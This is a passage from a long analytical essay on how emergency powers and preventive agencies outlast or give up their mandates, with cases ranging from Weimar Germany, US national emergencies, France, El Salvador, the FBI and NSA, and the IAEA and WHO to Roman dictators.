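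The Act was set to expire after four years, or earlier if a different government took office. The cabinet could not use it to abolish the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states, and it left the president's powers untouched. Two enabling acts from 1923 had also had expiry dates. The first lapsed after about three weeks, when the Social Democrats left the coalition, and the second lapsed in February 1924.

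In 1933 nobody was left who could enforce such limits. By July the Nazis were the only legal party. The government abolished the Reichsrat in February 1934, and when Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the president's powers. The Reichstag renewed the Act in 1937 and again in 1939, but by then the Nazis had chosen all its deputies. In May 1943 Hitler extended the Act indefinitely by decree, and it stayed in force until the Allies repealed it in September 1945. In Schmitt's terms, a commissarial dictatorship had become a sovereign one, even though the regime kept renewing the Act that authorized it.

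### The United States: renewal as routine

Many American emergencies have lasted because presidents found them useful and Congress could not easily end them. In the early 1970s, Watergate and the secret bombing of Cambodia led Congress to scrutinize presidential power. As Little recounts on History.com, a Senate special committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect. Franklin Roosevelt had declared one during the bank failures of 1933, and Harry Truman another during the Korean War in 1950. Richard Nixon had declared the other two, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971. Together, the four kept about 470 special legal provisions available to the president.

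The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set rules for new ones. According to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), the president must publish the declaration and name the legal provisions he intends to use. The Act also introduced the yearly renewal deadline. It originally let Congress end an emergency by a simple majority in each house, without the president's consent. It also required both houses to consider doing so every six months, a duty they largely ignored.

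The Act has a deliberate gap. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* points out that the Act does not explain what powers a declaration gives the president, because other laws do that. Goitein, in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts 137 provisions that grant these powers, on subjects from agriculture to the takeover of communications networks. The Act also does not define a national emergency, so the president decides what counts as one.

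Congress lost its main check on emergency powers because of an immigration case. An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his visa, but the House of Representatives reversed that decision under a law that let either house do so alone. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Congress can change a person's legal rights only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the president, who may veto it. The emergency law required both houses to vote, but it also bypassed the president, so the same reasoning applied.

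In 1985 Congress therefore changed the procedure to an ordinary joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in each house to end the emergency. If every member votes, a veto raises the number of votes needed from 218 to 290 in the House and from 51 to 67 in the Senate. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency over a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress could not override him. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency by law on 10 April 2023, as the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records. But President Joe Biden signed that resolution, and he had already planned to end the emergency the following month.

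The oldest emergency still in force in mid-2026 began on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency, most recently in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list kept by a law institute in New York. A president could defend the sanctions imposed under the emergency, since the United States still has serious disputes with Iran, but Congress could have put them in an ordinary law at any time in those forty-six years.

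The Brennan Center also records that the annual renewal deadline attracts little notice. A second Iranian emergency, from April 1980, seems never to have been renewed or ended. A third, from 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House published its renewal late and then went on as before.

Yet presidents later revoked 17 of the first 20 emergencies on the list. Those over Nicaragua, South Africa and Panama ended within a few years, once relations with those countries had changed. Other revocations mean less because a new emergency covered the same subject. For example, a 1990 emergency over chemical and biological weapons ended in 1994, when a broader one on weapons of mass destruction replaced it. Presidents have continued the broader one ever since.

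In early 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted 50 active emergencies, up from 32 in February 2020. Trump had declared 16 of the 50. Most emergencies since 1979 have relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets a president block transactions and freeze property to deal with a foreign threat. Goitein writes that presidents treated the act as a general power to impose sanctions and that Congress largely accepted this. The total is less alarming than it sounds because many of these emergencies are sanctions programmes against foreign governments, officials or criminals, but it does show how people in Washington came to treat declaring an emergency as routine paperwork.

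That habit made it easier to use declarations for other purposes. Before 2019, according to Goitein, presidents made only five declarations that did not involve IEEPA, all in response to sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. Trump's border emergency was the first declared expressly to bypass Congress in a policy dispute, and he said publicly, "I didn't need to do this." In 2022, Biden tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt after Congress failed to act, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, more than any earlier president in such a short time.

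### The tariff ruling

Two of those declarations led to the most important American ruling on emergency powers in decades. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and imposed tariffs of at least 10 per cent on almost every trading partner. The total rate on most Chinese goods peaked at 145 per cent. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before.

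On 20 February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" imports, arguing that a president who may ban imports must also be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority answered that a tariff is a different kind of power because it raises revenue, and the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. The government could not point to any other law in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The Act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, thought that tariffs had always been an ordinary way to regulate trade.

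Chief Justice John Roberts also discussed emergency powers in general, though only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. He noted that a president could use the power by declaring an emergency, that the government said no court could review the declaration, and that only a veto-proof majority in Congress could stop him. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's remark in a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that once a court reads a doubtful law as granting the president a power, Congress may find it "almost impossible" to get that power back.

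The Court thus limited what a president can do in an emergency, but it did not decide whether drug smuggling or a trade deficit is an emergency. The limit also took effect late, because lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but let the government keep collecting them during its appeal. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds*, puts the money at stake at $166 billion, from more than 330,000 importers. The government had returned over $115 billion by August 2026, but it was still arguing in November that only importers who had sued should get refunds.

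Trump replaced some of the lost tariffs almost immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), he turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary import charges of up to 15 per cent to deal with balance-of-payments problems. His government had earlier told an appeals court that this section had no "obvious application" to trade deficits. He also kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty-free treatment of small parcels. Losing one legal basis therefore left him with others, as with the overlapping legal grounds for American military strikes.

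But Section 122 has a limit of 150 days, which only Congress can extend. The new 10 per cent tariffs ran from February to July and then expired, whereas the same president could extend an ordinary emergency that year by signing a notice. *Trump's Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that importers are now suing over the expired tariffs as well.

### France: the exception becomes a law

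France gave its parliament the power to extend an emergency, which the American Act gives to the president. On 13 November 2015 gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency that night. He used a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. It let the interior minister confine people to a particular place, and it let prefects, who represent the state in each region, ban public gatherings and order searches without a judge's approval. To keep using these powers after twelve days, the government needed a new law from parliament.

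Parliament extended the emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years. The first extension passed a week after the attacks, with only six votes against in the National Assembly. The reasons then changed. In May 2016 the government wanted to protect the European football championship and the Tour de France, and in December the coming elections. The last extension, in July 2017, gave parliament time to pass a permanent law to replace the emergency.

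The powers seem to have been most useful at the beginning, when suspects did not expect them. By early February 2016 the police had carried out more than 3,000 searches, which found weapons and drugs but led to only a handful of terrorism investigations. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the parliamentary committee that monitored the emergency, had said in January that most of the benefit had passed. Parliament then extended the emergency five more times.

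On 14 July 2016, French president François Hollande said on television that France's state of emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people. The emergency powers already in force had not prevented the attack, so it was at best weak evidence for keeping them. But no politician wanted to defend ending the emergency that week, so parliament voted to extend it for another six months.

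The government also used the powers on people who had nothing to do with terrorism. World leaders met near Paris at the end of November 2015 for a climate conference, and the authorities banned the planned marches and confined about two dozen environmental activists to their home areas. Some of the activists went to court, but in December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, ruled against them. It reasoned that the law required a threat to public order, but not necessarily the one that had led to the emergency, and that violent protests would have distracted police from guarding against terrorists. The argument is coherent, but it means that an emergency declared for one reason can justify restrictions for almost any other. The authorities later kept some people away from demonstrations against changes to labour law.

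Two days before the emergency ended on 1 November 2017, President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put modified versions of four emergency powers into the ordinary criminal and security codes. The law let officials set up security zones around events, close places of worship that promoted terrorism, restrict suspects' movements, and search homes.

The new versions were milder. A judge had to approve each search beforehand. Officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house, and had to let the suspect work and see family. They could use the powers only to prevent terrorism, and so could no longer use them against climate protesters. The mandate was narrower and affected fewer people than it had during the emergency, but it lasted longer.

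Parliament also set the four powers to expire at the end of 2020. In December 2020, Parliament extended them for seven months, and in July 2021 it made them permanent. The government had also wanted to restrict some former prisoners' movements for up to two years instead of one, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, rejected that change.

Supporters of the 2017 law reasonably argued that an open-ended series of emergencies would have been worse, and that a legislature that thinks a power is necessary should put it in a proper law, with judges involved. The law satisfies part of the test that applied to emancipation, because elected representatives debated the powers and could have refused them. But the alternatives favoured the government each time. In 2017 the alternative was to extend the emergency again, and in 2021 it was to remove powers that the police had already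 used for almost six years. Parliament never had to decide whether it would have introduced such powers in an ordinary year.

### El Salvador: a popular exception

El Salvador's constitution has a stricter time limit than France's. A suspension of rights may last only thirty days, and the legislature may extend it for another thirty if the circumstances that caused it continue. Suspending the main protections for people under arrest requires the votes of three-quarters of all deputies.

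Over the last weekend of March 2022, gangs in El Salvador killed more than 80 people. President Nayib Bukele asked for a state of exception, and the Legislative Assembly approved it on 27 March. It lets police hold people for fifteen days, instead of three, before bringing them to a judge. Police do not have to explain the reason for an arrest or provide a lawyer at once, and they may intercept communications without a court order.

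The Assembly has extended these measures every month since. The latest extension, the 57th, runs from 27 November to 27 December 2026, according to Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026). In September, La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026) reported more than 93,000 arrests, which is about 1.5 per cent of the population.

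Everyday safety has improved enormously. El Salvador had more than 6,600 homicides in 2015, about 1,150 in 2021 and, by the official count, 114 in 2024. More than four-fifths of that fall came before the state of exception began, so the government cannot credit the exception with all of it. But homicides probably would not have fallen by another nine-tenths in three years without the mass arrests. The official figures leave out people killed by the security forces and those who die in prison, so the improvement looks somewhat larger than it is.

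Tobin (2026) notes in *The Hemisphere of Exceptions* that human rights groups and journalists have documented widespread abuses and unfair procedures. Bukele himself said in November 2024 that the authorities had released 8,000 innocent people. Many other detainees have waited years for a trial, and the Assembly has let prosecutors try hundreds of people together.

Polls have nevertheless found that large majorities of Salvadorans support the policy, and in February 2024 Bukele won re-election with about 85 per cent of the vote. Some people may hesitate to criticise the government to a pollster when the police can arrest them without giving a reason, but fear alone can hardly explain such a margin. For decades gangs had extorted shopkeepers and bus drivers and controlled who could enter a neighbourhood, and many people can now walk home at night.

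In El Salvador, the monthly deadline works as written but has no effect on the outcome, because opponents have had 57 opportunities to object and too few votes to block an extension. Bukele's party and its allies hold 57 of the Assembly's 60 seats, and the October extension received 57 votes, according to News Millenium's *Nueva prórroga del régimen de excepción garantizará la continuidad del clima* (2026). Parada's *Asamblea de El Salvador prorrogó por 55ª vez el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the Assembly used a shortened procedure in September. The courts are no obstacle either, because Bukele's party replaced all five judges of the constitutional chamber in May 2021, ten months before the exception began.

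The reasons for the extensions have also moved away from the constitutional test. The circumstances of March 2022, a sudden wave of murders, ended long ago. News Millenium says the October decree is meant to preserve the results already achieved, and reports 1,351 days without a homicide since Bukele took office. On this reasoning, the government could justify an extension whether murders rose, which would show that the country needs the exception, or fell, which would show that the exception is working. The government may be right that some gang members would return if it relaxed the exception, but it could test that by restoring normal arrest rules in one quiet province first.

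Tobin sees El Salvador as part of a wider pattern. Ecuador, Honduras, Peru and Jamaica have all repeatedly declared emergencies to fight crime, and he argues that their legislatures have grown used to renewing powers instead of debating alternatives. Temporary powers are poorly suited to crime, because it can fall a great deal but never ends. Tobin also thinks that emergency measures let leaders look decisive when people have lost confidence in parliaments and courts.

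El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, has said that the government will lift the state of exception when the people want it, according to Europa Press' *El vicepresidente de El Salvador* (2026). Under the constitution, however, the test is whether the circumstances continue, and the Assembly decides. The people who benefit from the measure are also usually not the ones it harms. A family whose street has become safe has good reason to want another month, while an innocent man in his third year of detention cannot vote to end it. Salvadorans can in principle vote the ruling party out in the next general election, which the Assembly has brought forward to 2027. The same reform abolished the limit on how often a president can be re-elected.

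## Do agencies created to prevent disasters keep to their task?

El Salvador's Assembly must vote every month to extend the country's state of exception, but a permanent agency continues without such a vote. An authority meant to prevent catastrophe would probably have to be permanent. American security agencies that work in secret and can use coercion have repeatedly gone beyond their original task. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) depend mostly on governments' consent, and their inspection and emergency work has stayed much closer to its purpose. The WHO's smallpox programme closed after the disease was eradicated.

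### The FBI and COINTELPRO

In 1924 Attorney General Harlan Fiske Stone told the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, to investigate only violations of federal law and to leave people's political opinions alone. The Bureau had recently helped round up suspected radicals and had spied on members of Congress. Stone's limit lasted about a decade. In August 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt privately asked the Bureau's director, J. Edgar Hoover, for general intelligence on communism and fascism in the United States. The request was reasonable, since hostile governments did have agents and sympathisers there. But Congress had not voted on it, nobody defined the "subversive activities" the FBI was to watch, and the FBI kept the task after the Second World War.

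In 1956 the FBI went beyond surveillance and began a secret programme to disrupt the Communist Party, called COINTELPRO (short for "counterintelligence program"). Officials turned to methods that no judge would see, partly out of frustration with Supreme Court rulings that made party members harder to prosecute. The FBI extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, Black organisations in 1967 and the student left in 1968. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, got people sacked and stirred up violence between rival groups. In November 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with a letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

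The public learned about COINTELPRO after activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, in March 1971 and mailed the files to newspapers. Hoover ended the program the next month. In 1975 the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church of Idaho, which could demand documents and question officials under oath. The committee counted 2,370 COINTELPRO actions. It also found that the FBI had opened more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives between 1960 and 1974, although prosecutors had brought no cases since 1957 under the laws against planning or advocating the government's overthrow.

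Successful prevention might explain the lack of prosecutions, but it cannot justify the FBI's investigation of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The FBI investigated the group for Communist influence for more than twenty-five years, even though an early report had found that the group avoided Communists.

Presidents and attorneys general could have stopped much of this, but several made use of it themselves. Lyndon Johnson had an FBI squad report to the White House from the 1964 Democratic convention. Superiors who benefit from an agency's work beyond its mandate have little reason to forbid it. In 1970, in a rare refusal, Hoover himself objected to a White House plan for more burglaries and mail opening, probably more to protect his agency than anyone's rights. His objection led President Richard Nixon to withdraw his approval within days.

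After the Church Committee reported, Attorney General Edward Levi wrote guidelines that tied domestic security investigations to evidence of violence and crime, and both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence. That court approved the next two expansions.

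### Section 215 and the telephone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI ask the FISA court to order the handover of "any tangible things" needed for a terrorism or espionage investigation. In 2006 Congress added a requirement that the items be relevant to the investigation. That May the court accepted that the calling records of millions of ordinary Americans were relevant, because they included records of terrorists' calls that analysts could find only by searching the whole collection. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been gathering such records since 2001 on the president's authority alone, and now it had a statute to rely on. It collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

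The search rules required analysts to have reasonable suspicion about a starting number. They used fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012, but they could follow three links from each one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, calculated that if every number had 75 new contacts, the second link would reach 5,625 numbers (75 × 75) and the third would reach 421,875.

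Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. The NSA's director told Congress that month that the agency's surveillance had helped against 54 terrorist plots or similar events. The oversight board examined the classified evidence and reported in January 2014 that it had found no case in which the telephone programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

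Three of the board's five members also concluded that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The other two disagreed. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that a programme should not be judged only by its past successes, because it might help to stop a large attack in future. That is reasonable, but the same argument would justify almost any database unless somebody estimates how likely it is to help.

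A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records was unlawful. In June Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which left the records with the telephone companies and let the NSA request only those within two links of a specific suspect. The NSA still received more than 500 million records in 2017. The next year it deleted everything it had collected under the new system, because companies had sent data that it had no right to hold, and by early 2019 it had stopped using the system. The system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

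Section 215 lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on a renewal, although the FBI could keep using it for investigations that had already begun. The sunset clause worked, but the NSA had already given up the best-known use of the power.

### Section 702 and searches about Americans

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, let agencies target foreigners outside the United States. It was far more useful. According to a government figure reported in Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under it. The FISA court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time and did not review each target, according to Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

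When Americans write to or call a target, the agencies may collect their communications too. The FBI can then search the collection for a particular American without showing a court probable cause. The government counted up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021, a figure inflated by one large hacking investigation and a broad counting method. The number fell to about 57,000 in 2023, after the FBI changed its systems.

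A court opinion released that year described some of the improper searches. Agents had looked up people arrested in protests over the police killing of George Floyd. An analyst who suspected foreign influence on a congressional campaign had searched for more than 19,000 of its donors, though only eight of the search terms had a strong enough link to foreign activity.

In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote, 212 to 212. Congress renewed Section 702 for two years and barred the FBI from searching the collection for information about Americans solely to find evidence of crime. But it also expanded the law to cover international drug trafficking and let agencies search the collection to vet foreigners seeking to travel to the United States.

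The next renewal failed. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported in April that the House had voted down both a five-year and an eighteen-month extension, and that Congress then extended the law for less than two weeks. A second stopgap moved the deadline to 12 June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). A three-year deal with moderate reforms seemed possible until President Trump picked Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing official who had used his post to attack the president's perceived enemies. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies then refused to renew the law, and it lapsed for the first time since 2008.

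Little has changed since the law lapsed. The court had approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, and the law keeps such orders in force until they expire. Companies that refuse to hand over data risk fines of $250,000 a day. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill any gap, if necessary. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. It also reports that in November the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees were pushing to renew the law before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was holding out for major reforms.

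The expiry date gave critics leverage they would not have had over a permanent law. But the deal collapsed over one appointment, whereas years of evidence about improper searches had never stopped a renewal. Many members of Congress had apparently been judging the people who held the power more than the power itself.

### The atomic energy agency after Iraq

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors used to concentrate on material that states had declared, at sites they had named. Iraq passed these inspections for years. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex where the IAEA regularly inspected other buildings.

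A failure like this usually leads to larger powers, and the IAEA got them, but it had to ask for them. Its staff separated the improvements that existing agreements allowed, such as taking environmental samples at places inspectors could enter, from those that needed new legal authority. For the second group, the agency's board approved a model treaty, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts it must declare much more of its nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts. It must also let inspectors check for undeclared activities, usually at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice in other buildings on a site they are already inspecting.

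States can refuse the protocol. More than 140 have brought it into force, but Brazil and Egypt refused for decades, and Iran applied it voluntarily only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. Inspectors gained new methods and access to more places, but their task was still to determine whether a state was diverting nuclear material or hiding it. The agency as a whole has changed more than its inspections have. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, it did more to help governments protect nuclear material from terrorists.

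### The WHO's international emergencies

Under a treaty called the International Health Regulations, the WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" and issue temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers for fever. A committee of outside experts gives advice. The recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, and governments may ignore them. Directors-General have made nine declarations since the current regulations took effect in 2007:

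| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Approximate length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 16 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Continuing | 151 so far |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 20 |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 10 |
| Ebola, Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| Covid-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
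| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 10 |
| Mpox | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 13 |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Continuing | 7 so far |

The Director-General both declares and ends emergencies, which would be dangerous in a national government. Yet seven of the nine emergencies have ended, after a median of 13 months. The most likely reason is that a Director-General gives up very little by ending one. A declaration brings attention and some money, but no police force or power to make law. Affected countries also have good reason to press for an end, because they may be losing trade and tourists.

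The polio emergency has lasted longer than the seven that have ended combined. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, the expert committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, and the Director-General extended the recommendations again. Bukhari (2026), in *Wild Poliovirus Transmission Persists in Afghanistan and Pakistan*, reports that the emergency continued despite a steady decline in cases. The WHO's reason is that the virus could spread again if countries relaxed, which is plausible for a disease so close to eradication.

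Still, under the International Health Regulations, temporary recommendations may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the WHO determines that there is an emergency. On a literal reading, the polio recommendations should have ended in 2015. The WHO presumably treats each finding that the emergency continues as a new determination. It also extended the recommendations from wild poliovirus to strains that descend from the live vaccine. A body that relies on its members' consent can therefore extend its measures past a time limit and widen their scope, although in this case the result was more vaccination against the same disease.

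In the 2026 Ebola emergency, the Director-General declared an emergency before convening the committee, which WHO (2026) acknowledged no Director-General had done before. He consulted the health ministers of both countries first, and the committee met two days after the declaration and agreed with him. The haste looks justified, because WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by 17 November. On 18 November the Director-General, again on the committee's advice, found that the emergency continued.

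Governments have also given the WHO a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General decided not to use for Ebola. allAfrica's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* reports that the amendments creating it took effect in September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states in the treaty. The United States had rejected them that July and left the WHO in January 2026.

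### Smallpox: a programme that closed

In 1967 the WHO began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox, which was still infecting more than ten million people a year. Mass vaccination alone had not worked in crowded countries, so teams looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated everyone around them. They could measure progress because smallpox leaves a distinctive rash, infects only humans and rarely spreads without visible symptoms.

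The last natural case of smallpox was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Merca, Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. Teams kept searching for at least two years after the last known case in each region, the WHO offered a reward for reporting a new one, and independent commissions checked the results. The World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Countries stopped routine vaccination, and the WHO wound down the programme over the following years.

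Some smallpox work continued after eradication. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still hold the virus, a WHO committee oversees research on it, and governments have repeatedly postponed destroying it. Many of the campaign's staff and methods moved to other vaccination programmes. But the WHO did not keep a worldwide smallpox organisation in case the disease returned.

### What separates the two groups

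A handful of famous cases cannot show how agencies behave on average, and few historians would study a secret agency that kept to its task. It is also hard to tell which features might explain why some agencies keep to their task and others don't, because secret agencies often have coercive powers and vague goals too. Agencies with only some of these features help to separate their effects.

National governments had agreed to the smallpox campaign, but the historian Paul Greenough found that vaccinators in India and Bangladesh in the 1970s sometimes broke into homes and vaccinated people by force. This coercion did real harm but did not make the programme permanent, probably because everyone knew what would count as the end. The FBI's search for subversives could have no such end point, because the category included people who had not yet done anything.

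A measurable goal lets outsiders judge how close an agency is to finishing, if they can see the evidence. It does not guarantee an early finish, as polio shows, but anyone could read the WHO's polio recommendations and count the extensions. By contrast, COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years before a burglary exposed it, and the bulk collection of telephone records ran for almost twelve before a leak did.

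The power to refuse matters most when its holder does not want what the agency produces. Presidents liked the FBI's political gossip, so they had little reason to refuse it, and the FISA court heard only the government's side when it approved the telephone programme. By contrast, a government that signs the Additional Protocol has to open its own factories to foreign inspectors, so it has a strong reason to read the text carefully before signing.

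### Were the narrow bodies merely weak?

The IAEA and the WHO may have kept to their tasks because they were too weak to do anything else. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. In early 2020 many governments restricted travel against the WHO's advice, and when the WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) told countries not to close their borders, the WHO could not make them comply. An authority that anyone can refuse will not stop the people Bostrom worries about. The WHO's success against smallpox does not show otherwise, because no government was trying to protect the virus.

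The objection is right about consent, but weakness is only part of the explanation. The FBI and the NSA's telephone programme both had enormous reach but prevented little that anyone could identify, so their expansion was not simply a necessary part of being effective.

Weapons inspectors in Iraq also had strong powers and kept to their task. After the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere in the country and to destroy what they found. The IAEA's team dismantled the nuclear programme, and by 1998 it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce a significant amount of weapons material. In March 2003, while the American and British governments were arguing for war, the agency's director told the Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He was right, and an agency looking for reasons to expand could easily have said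 the opposite.

A separate UN commission, UNSCOM, had similar powers over Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles. It relied on American help to intercept Iraqi communications. In 1999, newspapers reported that American intelligence had secretly used the commission's equipment to spy on Iraq's military for its own purposes, although the commission's public mandate had not changed.

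The UN inspectorates in Iraq were strong because the Security Council backed them with sanctions and the threat of force. The inspectors looked for weapons, while governments decided what to do if Iraq resisted, and any of the Council's five permanent members could veto a new measure. This division lets a body have strong powers of inspection without commanding an army, but it is slow and fails when the governments disagree. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years, whereas Bostrom's worst cases might leave only hours to respond.

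## When have emergency powers been given up?

The WHO gave up little when it closed the smallpox programme. Rulers with soldiers, police or censors have more to lose, but some of them have given up emergency powers too. A few resigned when nobody could have made them, some held powers that expired on a set date, and others gave way to courts, voters or parliaments. These cases can be hard to tell apart, because a leader may resign just before others would have forced them to.

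### Rome's dictators

Schmitt took his model of a temporary dictatorship from the early Roman Republic. When a crisis was too much for the ordinary officials, the Senate advised the two consuls, the republic's highest elected officials, to name a dictator. A consul could name almost anyone except himself. The dictator received one stated task, usually a war, and was supposed to leave when he finished it or after six months, whichever came first. The historian Devereaux (2022), in *Collections*, counts about 85 of these dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, slightly fewer than Kemp does, and none of these dictators seized the state.

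A Roman dictator stayed in office until he formally resigned in person, whereas a consul's term expired automatically, as Vervaet explains in *The Date, Modalities and Legacy of Sulla's Abdication of His Dictatorship* (2018).

The most famous example is the Roman dictator Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. In the traditional story, messengers found him ploughing his small farm in 458 BC and told him that an enemy had trapped a Roman army in the hills. He rescued the army, resigned after fifteen days and went home. Much of this is probably legend. Romans did not begin writing histories until about 200 BC, and Livy, whose version is the best known, wrote almost two centuries after that. Cincinnatus supposedly served as dictator again in 439 BC, for 21 days, to deal with a rich grain dealer who wanted to be king. But the Greek historian Dionysius of Halicarnassus knew of two older accounts in which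 there was no dictator.

The legend is still good evidence of what later Romans admired. A dictator who resigned early could expect the same admiration, and Devereaux thinks this made it politically wiser to solve the crisis quickly than to serve the full six months. Quintus Fabius Maximus, whose career is much better documented, gave up the office on time in 217 BC although Hannibal's army was still in Italy. He was later consul three more times.

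A dictator who wanted to stay in office would have had trouble. The other officials kept their posts and could refuse to cooperate, and he could not make laws alone. His soldiers were citizens who had served under him for a few months at most. Livy describes one dictator who tried to enlarge his task. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius took office to hammer a nail into the wall of Jupiter's temple, a ritual meant to end a plague, and then started raising troops for a war. The tribunes, who protected ordinary citizens against officials, all opposed him, and he resigned.

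### Sulla and Caesar

Rome then had no dictators for about 120 years. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC after winning a civil war. An assembly voted him the office while his soldiers were killing his opponents. His task was to write laws and put the republic back in order. He could legislate alone, the tribunes could not stop him, and he had no time limit. Vervaet argues that the task implied a duty to resign once it was complete, but only Sulla could decide when that was.

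Sulla did resign, though historians disagree about the date, with suggestions from the middle of 81 to the summer of 79 BC. Vervaet makes a careful case for early 79, which would mean Sulla held the office for a little over two years. According to the Greek historian Appian, Sulla made a speech in the Forum offering to account for his actions, dismissed his guards, and walked about with a few friends while the crowd stared. In his account, a boy followed Sulla home shouting abuse, and Sulla remarked that this young man would stop any future holder of such power from laying it down. The remark fits Caesar so neatly that someone probably invented it later.

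Sulla resigned the dictatorship when nobody could have forced him out, but he gave up less than it seemed. Thousands of his enemies were dead, he had filled the Senate with supporters, and his former soldiers had farms all over Italy that they would lose if his opponents returned. He retired to the coast near Naples and died in 78 BC. Within a decade his former lieutenants had undone important parts of his constitution, but the unlimited dictatorship he had invented remained a precedent the next general could use.

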